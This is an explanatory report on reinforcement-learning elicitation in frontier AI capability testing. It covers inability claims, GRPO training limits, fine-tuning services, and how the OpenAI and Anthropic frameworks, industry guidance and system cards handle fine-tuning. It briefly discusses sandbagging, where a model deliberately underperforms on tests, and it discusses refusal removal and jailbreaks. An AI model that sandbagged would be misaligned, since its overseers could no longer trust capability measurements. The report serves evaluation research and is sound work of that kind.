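# Reinforcement-learning elicitation in published frontier capability assessments

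## What is reinforcement-learning elicitation, and what does a claim of inability assert?

Reinforcement-learning elicitation (RL elicitation) is a way of finding out how capable someone could make an AI model in a dangerous field. Testers give the finished model tasks in a field such as hacking or virology, score its attempts, and train it towards the attempts that scored well. Then they measure what the trained model can do. The method is used in safety testing of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, and it matters most when the other tests look reassuring. A low score on a hacking test reflects what the model could do as it stood, with whatever help the testers gave it. Someone who holds the model's parameters, or who can pay for a service that trains the model further, may be able to get it to perform better.

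### Thresholds, tests and the claim

Developers publish such results in a system card, the testing and safety report released with a new model (some companies call it a model card). They usually assess the model under a safety framework, a company policy that names certain capabilities in advance and commits the company to stronger safeguards once a model has one of them. The level at which that commitment takes effect is called a capability threshold. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a threshold called High. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model reaches High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get without the model.

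Nobody can check this directly, so testers use proxy tasks. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) describes the process for cyberattacks. The developer starts with a risk model, such as a technical non-expert who uses the system to attack critical national infrastructure as effectively as an apprentice-level attacker, and derives proxy tasks from it. In cybersecurity these are often capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to recover a hidden string. In a dangerous-capability test, the model attempts such tasks under stated conditions. The developer then uses the score to argue how likely the model is to enable the attack in the risk model.

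Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI make an inability claim about the company's o3, a 2025 reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering). They describe it as below High in both biology and cybersecurity. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) contains the general pattern, in which a system is safe because it crosses none of a set of capability thresholds.

Goemans and colleagues define inability as not being capable of something "even absent any safeguards", so a claim of inability is different from a claim that safeguards will hold. A model's refusal to write malware, for example, is not evidence that it is unable to. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) include fine-tuning (further training aimed at particular tasks) in the standard form of the argument for inability. A red team (people playing the attacker) works out how users could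 cause the harm if the model had no restrictions, and designs proxy tasks that any such plan would require. The model must fail those tasks even after being fine-tuned on them, and the developer must have reason to think that the fine-tuning brings out any ability the model has.

Put fully, then, an inability claim says that no elicitation method within the budget of the relevant actor brings the model's score up to the threshold. Elicitation here means all the work that goes into getting a model's best performance before scoring it. Write S(e) for the score under method e, B for what the actor can spend, and T for the score that stands in for the capability threshold. The claim is

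S(e) < T for every method e that costs no more than B.

Testers measure S(e) only for the few methods they try. They have to infer that other methods would also score below T, and that inference depends on how far the best tested score is below T. If T is 60% and the best tested score is 25%, an untried method would have to add 35 points to overturn the claim. If the best tested score is 55%, five points are enough. When the measured score is lower than what a relevant actor could get, evaluators call this under-elicitation.

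The threshold T and the budget B are both less precise than the inequality's notation suggests. Frameworks state their thresholds in words, so somebody has to choose T, and the proxy is better at ruling a capability out than in. Wallace and colleagues treat a poor result on their cyber tests as a strong sign that key skills are missing, but do not treat a good one as proof of High. For B, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an overview of practice among the industry body's member developers, ties the right amount of elicitation to what relevant adversaries could realistically achieve with their resources. Developers do not always say what those resources are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a graded review, quotes one framework with the same rule and gives it 75% on this point, noting that it could say more about the resources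 it assumes threat actors have. Wallace and colleagues are unusually specific: they assume an attacker who has machine-learning expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect data in the field, and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

### The forms of elicitation

The methods differ in how many resources they require. Prompting requires almost none. Testers rephrase the task, show a few solved examples, or ask for step-by-step reasoning, all of which any user can do.

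A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated steps. A model that only returns text cannot probe a network, but it might be able to if connected to a command line. Clymer and colleagues concede that a red team will probably not find the best scaffold for a given task, so it has to argue instead that its own scaffold is close enough to what a bad actor would build.

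Testers can also allow repeated attempts and report pass@k, the share of tasks that the model solves at least once in k tries. This is a fair measure of what an attacker gets only if the attacker can recognise a success. An attacker can tell at once that a flag has been captured, but might work on a laboratory protocol for weeks before finding a subtle error in it. For multiple-choice questions, testers can take a majority vote over many answers, though Wallace and colleagues found that adding more answers to the vote brought no further improvement on two biology tests.

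Refusals are a different obstacle because they lower a model's score without lowering its ability. When OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss (anyone can download the parameters) on a set of free-response biology questions, the released version scored 0.0 because it declined to answer. Testers therefore use a helpful-only model, a version trained or altered not to refuse. The Frontier Model Forum reasons that even attackers with few resources can get past refusals with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into complying) or basic fine-tuning.

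Supervised fine-tuning goes further and changes what the model can do. Experts or a stronger model write good solutions, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar text. In March 2024, before the first reasoning models came out, Clymer and colleagues called this the gold standard for inability arguments. If a model still fails after training on good demonstrations, that is strong evidence that it cannot do the task, or at least cannot do it with the strategies demonstrated.

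RL elicitation trains a model using tasks and a way of scoring answers, without demonstrations, so the model can arrive at strategies that nobody wrote down for it. Testers normally combine it with less resource-intensive methods, running the training inside a scaffold and on a model that no longer refuses. Clymer and colleagues wanted developers to use RL elicitation too, but thought that its failures were weaker evidence of inability than those of supervised fine-tuning.

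### How the training works, and where it stalls

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a model only for the result of each attempt. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) describes the common recipe, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at one task, and a grader gives each attempt a reward, in the simplest case 1 for success and 0 for failure. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. The difference, called the advantage, sets the direction and size of the update to the model's parameters.

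Take eight attempts of which two succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of +0.75 and each failure one of −0.25. The update makes the text of the two successes more likely and the text of the six failures less likely. Then the model tries the next task, and the cycle repeats, perhaps thousands of times. Now let all eight fail. The average is 0, every advantage is 0, and the model's parameters do not move. Beliaev calls the tasks where this keeps happening the dead zone. (Eight successes out of eight teach nothing either; in his account the signal peaks when about half the attempts succeed.)

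So the training needs some early successes to work with, and how likely they are is a matter of simple probability. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, a group of G attempts contains at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − p)^G.

*Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also subtracts p^G, the probability that every attempt in a group succeeds, but that term is negligible on hard tasks. At a 2% success rate, a group of 64 attempts includes at least one success with probability 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%, so the model can learn from most groups. At a 0.01% success rate, that probability is about 0.6%, and more than 99 in 100 groups are wasted computation. When p is very small, the formula is close to G × p, so an attacker can make up for a lower success rate only with proportionally more attempts.

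A score of zero does not show that p is zero. If a model fails a task ten times out of ten, its true success rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level. After 64 failures out of 64, the upper bound is still about 4.6%. Either rate would give reinforcement learning plenty of successes to reinforce.

Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested on a small scale what happens when a model never succeeds at a task. They asked a model of 1.5 billion parameters to find the route from the centre of a star-shaped network, with ten branches of ten nodes each, to a named endpoint. It never produced a correct answer, and it still produced none after training with an ordinary algorithm or with any of three others designed to help when rewards are rare. They then used the ordinary algorithm with an equal number of easier puzzles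 mixed in, with five branches of five nodes, and the model learned to solve the hard ones too.

The choice of easier puzzles mattered a good deal. The model learned to explore two branches and stop when trained on networks with only two branches, and to look the answer up when the branches were very short. Neither helped with the original task. This toy problem requires no knowledge of the world, so it would be rash to apply the result directly to virology. But it does show that the barrier depends on the training set as well as the model, and a patient attacker has some control over the training set.

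Other methods help the model during training and later remove the help. Liao and colleagues give it a hint drawn from a known solution, and Beliaev starts it partway through a correct solution. An attacker would need worked solutions to use either method, or a set of tasks of increasing difficulty to train the model on easier tasks first. Hacking competitions already provide such a set, with challenges from high-school to professional level. A similar set is unlikely to exist for the later stages of making a weapon.

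This is presumably why Clymer and colleagues are cautious. A failed run may mean that the ability is out of reach, or only that the trainers never found the first successes. A successful run is much easier to interpret, provided the grader was sound.

### Three uses of reinforcement learning

A system card may mention reinforcement learning without describing any RL elicitation, because developers use the technique for different purposes. Wallace and colleagues' work on gpt-oss includes all of them.

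Developers now generally use reinforcement learning in the ordinary training of reasoning models. OpenAI, for example, had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning on broad data before anyone tested it for dangerous capabilities. This training raises capability, but its purpose is to build the product. It also affects how much further training can add. Wallace and colleagues expected their additional training to bring targeted improvements in particular high-risk areas but no dramatic change in general ability.

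Another is the removal of refusals, in which the grader rewards the model for complying with unsafe requests. In the gpt-oss work, this brought refusal rates close to 0% without lowering scores on a general science benchmark. The result is a helpful-only model with the same knowledge of virology as before.

In this report, RL elicitation means training a model with a grader that rewards correct answers to tasks from the hazardous domain, to see how far the capability will rise. OpenAI's term "malicious fine-tuning" covers both this and the removal of refusals, so the two are easy to confuse. A developer that reports tests on a helpful-only model has dealt with refusals but may not have trained the model on the dangerous task. If the card doesn't mention such training, readers can't tell whether it took place.

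### Who can do this: reinforcement fine-tuning services

Until late 2024, outsiders could not buy a service for training a leading closed model in this way. On 6 December 2024, OpenAI announced an alpha programme for reinforcement fine-tuning, a service in which customers train the company's model with their own tasks and graders. The following spring, it opened the service to verified organisations, which could use it to train o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning updates*, the forum post that announced the opening, calls it the first chance to fine-tune one of the company's reasoning models. By 23 May 2025, the company had published a worked example, *Exploring Model Graders for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*.

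The customer uploads up to 50,000 tasks and defines a grader, which can be a simple text match or another model that scores answers against a rubric. The platform then samples several answers to each task, scores them and updates the model. OpenAI's guide to the service, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, says a few dozen good examples can be enough to see whether the method helps. It also states the limit described above, that a customer cannot use the service to improve a model at a task where its success rate is 0%. Customers have typically wanted models to write working code, extract facts from messy text or apply complicated rules correctly.

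Such a service matters for the budget B in an inability claim because the attacker doesn't have to pay for infrastructure. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post on the Alignment Forum, put the spending needed for the top account tier at $1,000. It also reported that the service accepted only single-turn tasks, so a customer could not train the model on a long break-in against a live machine that responds to the model's actions, although the post left open whether some of OpenAI's own tools would work.

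OpenAI also screens the training data and tests the finished model against 13 categories of harmful output. It blocks deployment if the model fails too many examples in any category. One category covers instructions for illicit acts in general, but none is specific to biological weapons or hacking. The tests check whether the model will produce harmful output, not how much better it has become at skills with many innocent uses, such as finding errors in a laboratory protocol.

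OpenAI is closing the service in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. Organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to create training jobs since 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days have been unable to do so since 2 July. The remaining customers will lose access to new training jobs on 6 January 2027. Reinforcement fine-tuning may end sooner, because OpenAI has scheduled o4-mini and its fine-tuned version to shut down on 23 October 2026, and the guide lists no other model that supports the method.

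Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, offers a similar service. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* lists o4-mini as generally available and GPT-5, a much stronger model, as in private preview, so a customer's subscription may not include it. Anyone with the hardware and skill can run the whole procedure on a downloaded copy of an open-weight model. No company checks the data or the result, and the developer cannot withdraw the copy afterwards.

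## What do safety frameworks and official guidance ask evaluators to do about fine-tuning?

A developer can leave out RL elicitation and still fully comply with its own safety framework, because these frameworks mostly describe the aim of a test and leave the method to the testers. OpenAI bases the method on the access attackers will have, so it expects fine-tuning for some releases and not for others. Anthropic asks for a convincing argument and specifies few details of the tests that support it.

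### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

In the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), OpenAI aims for evaluations that approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract from the model OpenAI plans to deploy. The measures it lists for this are running the model at its most capable settings, using a version that almost never refuses on the relevant tests, and giving it the best scaffolds available at the time.

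OpenAI says testers should adapt these measures to the access that attackers are likely to have, for example by "doing finetuning if the weights will be released" (the weights are the model's parameters). The passage does not distinguish between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A team that used only supervised fine-tuning on expert demonstrations to test an open-weight model could therefore say it had followed the example. But it might not have met the general aim, because an attacker with the weights could go on to use reinforcement learning.

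The wording doesn't call for fine-tuning a closed model that customers can only prompt. Customers of reinforcement fine-tuning services never hold the weights but can train the model, so the principle of matching the attacker's access applies to these services, although the example does not. The principle also limits the testing required, since a test matched to OpenAI's service would train the model only on the kinds of task and data that the service accepted.

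Opening such a service can also mean that an existing model needs a new assessment. OpenAI applies the framework to significant changes in how it deploys an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights, but only if the change means that the existing report on the model's capabilities or safeguards no longer reasonably applies. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases.

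However, under a footnote in the framework, if OpenAI fine-tunes a model that it has already placed below High, the new version will ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly. This is a sensible default for a model fine-tuned to write in a house style. It works less well for reinforcement learning on hazardous or closely related tasks, because the most direct way to find out whether the training raised the capability is to test the trained model.

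#### What changed from the first version

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023, a year before it offered reinforcement fine-tuning. In explaining its choice of risk categories, OpenAI wrote that fine-tuning or other domain-specific enhancements, such as tailored prompts, might better elicit a model's capabilities.

When the second version of OpenAI's framework appeared, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that it no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", although he was glad overall that the company had updated the framework. In its change log, OpenAI describes the revision as adding detail on elicitation and making clear that the company will consider a range of techniques to approximate the high end of what attackers would do.

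These accounts are compatible, because a company can explain its approach to elicitation at greater length and, in the same revision, make a previously required method depend on the release. Adler's complaint is the more important one for closed models, because the new wording lets a developer skip fine-tuning without explaining why.

#### The lower bound and the order of testing

OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. A score below the threshold therefore supports an inability claim only if it leaves some margin for untried methods. OpenAI says it takes this uncertainty into account and reassesses its evaluations as techniques improve, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be, so a reader who knows that a model scored 20 points below the threshold can't tell whether OpenAI would have accepted a gap of 5.

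OpenAI's framework first puts every model it covers through automated tests, each with a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. If the model stays below those scores, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks High capability and recommend no further action. The group can also request a "deep dive", which could include red-teaming by human experts, laboratory studies, work by outside evaluators or anything else the group asks for. An RL elicitation run would qualify as part of a deep dive, though OpenAI does not list it as an example.

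The process can therefore end before anyone considers further training. That seems reasonable when the automated scores are far below the threshold, but it is less reassuring when a model scores low because it has had little practice at the type of task in the test. Training would fix that, but the low score lets the testers stop before trying it.

OpenAI treats sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in a test, as a separate problem that needs more research. It proposes either an elicitation method that overcomes the behaviour, which it does not specify, or a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored had it tried. The upper bound would let a developer reason about performance it had not observed. Developers could do the same for RL elicitation if anyone had a good estimate of how much the training adds.

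#### The 2026 additions

In May 2026, OpenAI published a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new legal requirements. The document covers California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which has an appendix on model elicitation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats that one-time elicitation gives a lower bound on capability. It adds that OpenAI builds in safety margins and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out that the model had done so.

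That precaution is an alternative to RL elicitation. A developer that assumes the capability is present and applies the stronger safeguards does not claim that the model lacks the capability, so it does not have to show that such a claim would hold against an attacker who can pay for further training. The option is harder to use for an open-weight model, because most safeguards that a company runs around its own service do not apply to downloaded copies.

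The older framework stayed in force after the companion document was published. OpenAI (2026) described it that same day as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company was still applying it in September 2026, when *Path to Astra* placed a model at Critical, the level above High, for the first time. OpenAI plans to revise the framework, however. In an August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it announced changes meant to bring monitoring, alignment (making models behave as their developers intend) and security together across training and deployment. The post does not discuss elicitation.

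The post is still relevant to RL elicitation because the rules it describes affect how much computing power and time a run takes. OpenAI now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as its Sol model. It estimates that monitoring takes computing power equal to about 20% of the inference being monitored (inference is running a model rather than updating it). It also applies its strictest security rules to all cyber-related work, and in August many of its research workloads were still on hold until they met the new standard. Training a model to break into computers would presumably fall under all of these rules, even if the only purpose were to measure how good it could get. If a framework asked for RL elicitation in cybersecurity, the experiment would be riskier and slower than it would have been a year earlier.

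### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. In version 3.4 (2026), effective from 8 July, the company says it cannot yet specify in great detail in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It bases its recommendations on strong arguments for safety instead. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that companies may disagree about what a good risk assessment looks like. The thresholds themselves do not establish whether a risk assessment should include fine-tuning.

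They do describe the attackers in some detail. The threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapon concerns individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. The threshold for novel weapons concerns a well-resourced team. Anthropic's example is a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading institutions. For automated research and development, the company considers teams backed by the most powerful states, and malicious insiders with the highest levels of access.

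Anthropic also describes what a developer should be able to argue once a model reaches each threshold. For every threshold, the argument has to cover theft of the weights as well as ordinary use of the product. For novel weapons and automated research, it should also cover stolen weights that someone has modified. These passages set a standard for safeguards, not for capability tests. They are industry-wide recommendations that Anthropic does not promise to meet alone.

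Still, they are hard to reconcile with a test that involves no training. A programme with millions of dollars has resources similar to those of the attacker whom Wallace and colleagues assumed for gpt-oss, who could run reinforcement learning. If theft of the weights is a realistic possibility, an inability claim about novel weapons that rests on prompting and scaffolds omits training that the relevant team could afford. A developer might answer, perhaps rightly, that its security makes theft very unlikely, but that is an argument about safeguards rather than inability.

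When Anthropic adopted version 2.0 of the policy in October 2024, it reviewed the policy's first year and found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts, and chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step (Anthropic, 2026, the policy's revision history). The company judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low and began to track such gaps systematically. It also lengthened the interval between rounds of testing from three months to six, partly because a strict timetable had encouraged rushed elicitation.

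The same review shows that safety margins are hard to quantify. The first policy had mentioned a buffer for a sixfold scale-up, but Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish it. Anthropic could not predict such a buffer confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. A buffer for later fine-tuning would be just as hard to quantify, and perhaps harder, because the developer would have to predict what other people will do with the model.

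### The Frontier Model Forum's guidance

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have also published frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum's April 2025 report drew on its members' frameworks and on outside guidance. That guidance includes the US AI Safety Institute's NIST AI 800-1, on managing the risk that people misuse AI models, and the elicitation guidelines of METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. The report is not binding, and the Forum calls it a snapshot of a fast-changing practice, but it covers the practical details of elicitation more closely than the companies' own frameworks do.

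How much elicitation a model receives depends first on the type of assessment, of which the Frontier Model Forum describes three. A relative assessment compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model already considered safe. A bottleneck assessment checks whether the model has a specific skill that attackers currently lack, such as troubleshooting laboratory work. In a threat simulation, people or models carry out a large part of an attack under safe conditions. After an early screening, models well below the frontier typically undergo none of these assessments.

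In a relative assessment, testers should apply techniques such as worked examples and step-by-step reasoning consistently to both models, and should check that a low score does not merely reflect refusals or sandbagging. The Forum does not list fine-tuning among the practices for this stage. Consistency is enough to compare two models fairly as they stand, but it does not guarantee a fair comparison after training, because the new model might gain more from the same training than the old one did.

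The Frontier Model Forum gives its advice on fine-tuning under bottleneck assessments. In these, testers need to know what different attackers could get out of the model in favourable conditions, which the Forum calls maximal capability evaluation. Attackers range from sophisticated ones, who might have the resources to remove a model's safety restrictions, to unsophisticated ones, who rely on common tools and known jailbreaks. Testers consider how much each type would invest and which techniques it could use. If a model is only slightly better than the last one, the Forum allows testers to use earlier assessments to estimate the gains from elicitation, but a larger jump calls for more experiments.

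One good practice the Forum lists is to keep low-refusal models (its term for helpful-only models) for assessment, "potentially including additional fine-tuning for capabilities of concern". This is the closest the Forum comes to recommending RL elicitation, which would be a natural way to do such fine-tuning. But "potentially" makes the fine-tuning optional, and the Forum does not say when a developer should do it, so a company that had only removed refusals could fairly claim to follow the advice.

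The Frontier Model Forum says that testing with minimal restrictions and additional training accounts for the plausible case in which motivated attackers gain access to similar capabilities. That reasoning seems to support requiring the additional training for the models closest to a threshold, rather than leaving it optional.

In another item, however, the Forum advises evaluators to work with the company's post-training teams, who know how to get the most from a model, and to ask which methods would be realistic for relevant adversaries. It then lists the techniques that outside actors currently have: systematic prompting, scaffolding tools, and ways to use more computing power while the model answers, such as longer reasoning. The list omits fine-tuning, although the next practice is based on the premise that even attackers with few resources can do basic fine-tuning.

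Perhaps the Forum had closed models in mind when it drew up the list, or thought of fine-tuning only as a way to remove refusals. The omission matters because an evaluator who took the list as the definition of what attackers can do would have no reason to train the model. The list was incomplete when it appeared, because outsiders could already train open-weight models. The Forum does add that the range of realistic approaches will probably grow.

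The Frontier Model Forum also notes that outsiders often find better techniques soon after a release, so it recommends that developers leave a buffer for improvement, treat a result as valid for a limited time, or do both. It expects the improvement to come from better prompting strategies or tools, and doesn't suggest a size for the buffer. A buffer based on past gains from prompting would be too small if training added much more, and a time limit on the result has little effect once people have downloaded an open-weight model.

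Evaluators should also sort a model's failures by cause. Some come from a poor prompt or a broken tool and are easy to fix. Some are limits that particular adversaries could overcome in some circumstances, and others are fundamental constraints on what the model can do. However, a failed test does not show which of these is the cause. Failure on a hacking challenge after RL elicitation is better evidence of a fundamental constraint than failure after a week of prompting, but it is not proof.

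The Frontier Model Forum says a bottleneck assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after the team receives the model, or longer if early results are worrying. Testers would struggle to build a set of tasks, check the grader and run the training in that time unless they had done most of the work on an earlier model. The short schedule may explain the optional wording just as well as any disagreement over principle does.

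No one has proposed a general rule for when to stop eliciting. Google DeepMind acknowledged in April 2025 that there is no clear boundary to how much elicitation should be done. The Forum's answer is to match what relevant adversaries would realistically achieve, which sets a partial limit by ruling out methods that no such adversary could afford. Evaluators must still choose whether to spend that budget on better scaffolds, more attempts or reinforcement learning, and they won't know which would have raised the score most until they have tried them.

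### The STREAM reporting standard

If frameworks leave the method open, readers depend on the developer to report what it did. STREAM, the Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports, is a checklist for such reporting. It was written in consultation with experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capability, but not red-teaming or studies of how much a model helps human participants. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) sets out STREAM's 28 criteria and applies them to three reports.

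Three of the criteria concern elicitation. A report should specify the exact model version tested, state which safety mitigations were active and how the testers adapted their elicitation to them, and describe the elicitation techniques in sufficient detail. None of the three requires a developer to fine-tune the model. A company could meet them by explaining that it used prompts and a scaffold and did no further training. None of the reports that Reed and colleagues examined gave full details of elicitation.

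Other STREAM criteria would help a reader judge how much a missing training step matters. STREAM asks developers to state which results would rule a capability in or out, report scores under alternative testing conditions, say what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong, and predict performance in the near future. A developer that did all of this would have to state how far it thinks a model could improve. Following STREAM's guidance, Reed and colleagues counted a sensitive detail as reported if the developer had explained the omission and a third party had attested to it. A company could therefore have an RL elicitation run confirmed without publishing its method.

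The table compares the wording of the company frameworks, the industry guidance and the reporting standard.

| Text | Position on fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Actor whose resources count |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Expected if the weights will be released; otherwise depends on attackers' access | Not named in the elicitation rules | The adversary in the threat model, at the high end of expected effort |
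| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Not named in the passage on elicitation, which treats results as a lower bound | Not named in that passage | Not specified in that passage |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 (July 2026) | Thresholds call for a strong argument and prescribe no particular test | Not named in the thresholds | Varies by threshold, from people with basic training to teams backed by top-tier states |
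| Frontier Model Forum, capability assessments (April 2025) | Optional addition to low-refusal test models | Not among the listed practices | Relevant adversaries, given their resources and alternatives |
| STREAM, version 1, as given by Reed and colleagues | No method required; the developer should describe what it used | Not named in the checklist | Not specified; the developer should explain its threat model |

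## What do OpenAI's system cards for closed models report?

Six of OpenAI's system cards for closed models, dated December 2024 to September 2026, do not describe any reinforcement learning on hazardous tasks as part of the capability tests. Most mention special training for those tests, but the only purpose OpenAI states for it is to stop the model from refusing.

### Four labels

This report uses four labels to compare developers' documents. *RL elicitation reported* means the developer describes reinforcement learning on tasks from the hazardous domain, done to measure capability. *Other fine-tuning or a helpful-only model reported* covers any other training for the tests, including training the developer mentions but does not specify. *Caveat only* means the developer warns that more elicitation could raise the scores but describes no training for the tests. *Nothing said* means the document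 has neither this warning nor any mention of such training.

Each label applies to a single claim rather than to a whole card, because a developer may test biology with a helpful-only model and hacking with the released one. The label describes only what the card reports about the testing.

### The wording from o1 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI assessed its models up to GPT-4.5 under the first version of its framework, which rated each risk category Low, Medium, High or Critical. The company could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was below High.

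In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) rated o1, an early reasoning model, Low for cybersecurity and autonomy and Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The testers' methods included scaffolding, prompting and "custom model training", a phrase that could cover anything from removing refusals to reinforcement learning on hacking challenges. Several of the biology tests used a "pre-mitigation" model, a research version without the released model's safety training. One row of results is labelled "fine-tuned", but it is for the older GPT-4o, in a test of whether AI agents could automate laboratory tasks such as ordering DNA.

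The hacking scores for o1 show why the missing detail matters. With twelve attempts at each capture-the-flag challenge, the released model solved 46% of the high-school challenges, 13% of the collegiate ones and 13% of the professional ones. The earlier o1-preview had solved 50%, 25% and 16%, and OpenAI attributed most of the gap to o1-preview being better at following instructions. So the newer model lost points for reasons other than hacking skill, and training on similar tasks might well have recovered them. METR tested an earlier version of o1 on other tasks and estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious. It did not consider its result a good upper bound on what fine-tuning could achieve.

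OpenAI warned that more prompting or fine-tuning, longer attempts, new kinds of interaction or other scaffolds "could elicit behaviors beyond what we observed" in tests by the company or its outside partners. It has reused this caveat ever since.

Eight weeks later, in the card for the smaller o3-mini, OpenAI (2025) changed "could" to "are likely to". It still listed custom model training among its methods, and now explained that it had trained the pre-mitigation model to comply even when the answer would be unsafe. It rated o3-mini Low for cybersecurity and Medium for autonomy, its first Medium in that category. It argued that the model was not High for autonomy because it did poorly on tests of real-world machine-learning research. If more fine-tuning is likely to bring out more capability, that argument depends heavily on how far the scores fell short of High.

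OpenAI dropped the stronger wording in less than a month. Its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) uses "could" again, as do the later cards. Deep research is a product that carries out long web searches and is built on an early version of o3. OpenAI rated it Medium in all four categories. The card's summary of test methods mentions only custom scaffolding and prompting, but the paragraph containing the caveat still lists custom post-training (training after the initial phase on large amounts of text). Given this mismatch, a method's absence from a list is weak evidence that OpenAI had stopped using it.

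The deep research card describes outcome-based reinforcement learning, but as a way of building the product. The model learned to browse by attempting research tasks, and another model graded its answers against known solutions or rubrics. OpenAI therefore had the tools for RL elicitation in at least one domain by February 2025. The card doesn't report whether anyone used them to elicit hacking or virology capabilities.

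Two days later, OpenAI (2025) again listed only custom scaffolding and prompting, this time for GPT-4.5. It rated this large general-purpose model Low for cybersecurity and autonomy. The hacking scores (53%, 16% and 2% for the three levels) come from the version with full safety training. The cybersecurity claim therefore gets the label "caveat only".

In April, OpenAI (2025) included training in the list again, writing that testers of o3 and o4-mini had used custom post-training, e.g. to create a helpful-only model. This is the most specific of the six statements. The "e.g." means that testers may have used other kinds of training too, but the results distinguish only between launch candidates and helpful-only versions, with or without web browsing.

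OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) lists scaffolding and prompting but not training, although some of its biology scores come from a helpful-only version that must have been trained differently from the released one. OpenAI released other models in the sixteen months between these two cards, so comparing them doesn't show when the wording changed.

| Model and date | Level the model was said not to reach | Version tested | Training mentioned for the tests | Caveat | Label |
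|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | Medium in cybersecurity and autonomy; High elsewhere | Pre-mitigation and released | "Custom model training", unspecified | "could" | Other fine-tuning |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | Medium in cybersecurity; High elsewhere | Pre-mitigation and released | The same, plus training to comply | "are likely to" | Other fine-tuning or helpful-only |
| Deep research, February 2025 | High in all four categories | Pre-mitigation and released | Custom post-training, in one passage of two | "could" | Other fine-tuning |
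| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Medium in cybersecurity and autonomy; High elsewhere | Released, for the hacking tests | None in the list of methods | "could" | Caveat only, for cybersecurity |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | High in all three categories | Helpful-only and launch candidates | Custom post-training, for example to remove refusals | "could" | Other fine-tuning or helpful-only |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Critical in biology; High in self-improvement | Helpful-only, for some biology tests | None in the list of methods | "could" | Helpful-only for biology; caveat only for self-improvement |

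### The case for o3 and o4-mini in biology

The card for o3 and o4-mini was OpenAI's first under the second version of the framework, and it is detailed enough to show how OpenAI got from test results to conclusions. In biology, OpenAI had to show that the models would not give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. It wrote that several evaluations put its models "on the cusp" of providing such help, and that it expected models to cross the threshold in the near future.

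Four months earlier, OpenAI had argued that o1 could not enable non-experts to create biological threats because the work requires hands-on laboratory skills that models cannot replace. If that were the only consideration, extra training on written questions would hardly matter. But by April the company was relying on tests of how well a model could explain laboratory work and diagnose failures in it, and training can improve both skills.

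One test used long questions on five stages of making a biological weapon, from the initial idea to release. The helpful-only versions of o3 and o4-mini scored above 20% at every stage, while the launch candidates refused all the operational planning steps. OpenAI noted that the test was close to saturation, the point at which it can no longer distinguish between strong models.

Another evaluation had 350 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments, some with images. Every model scored above the average human expert's 40%, including the much older GPT-4o, so the result is not evidence for or against a claim about o3 in particular.

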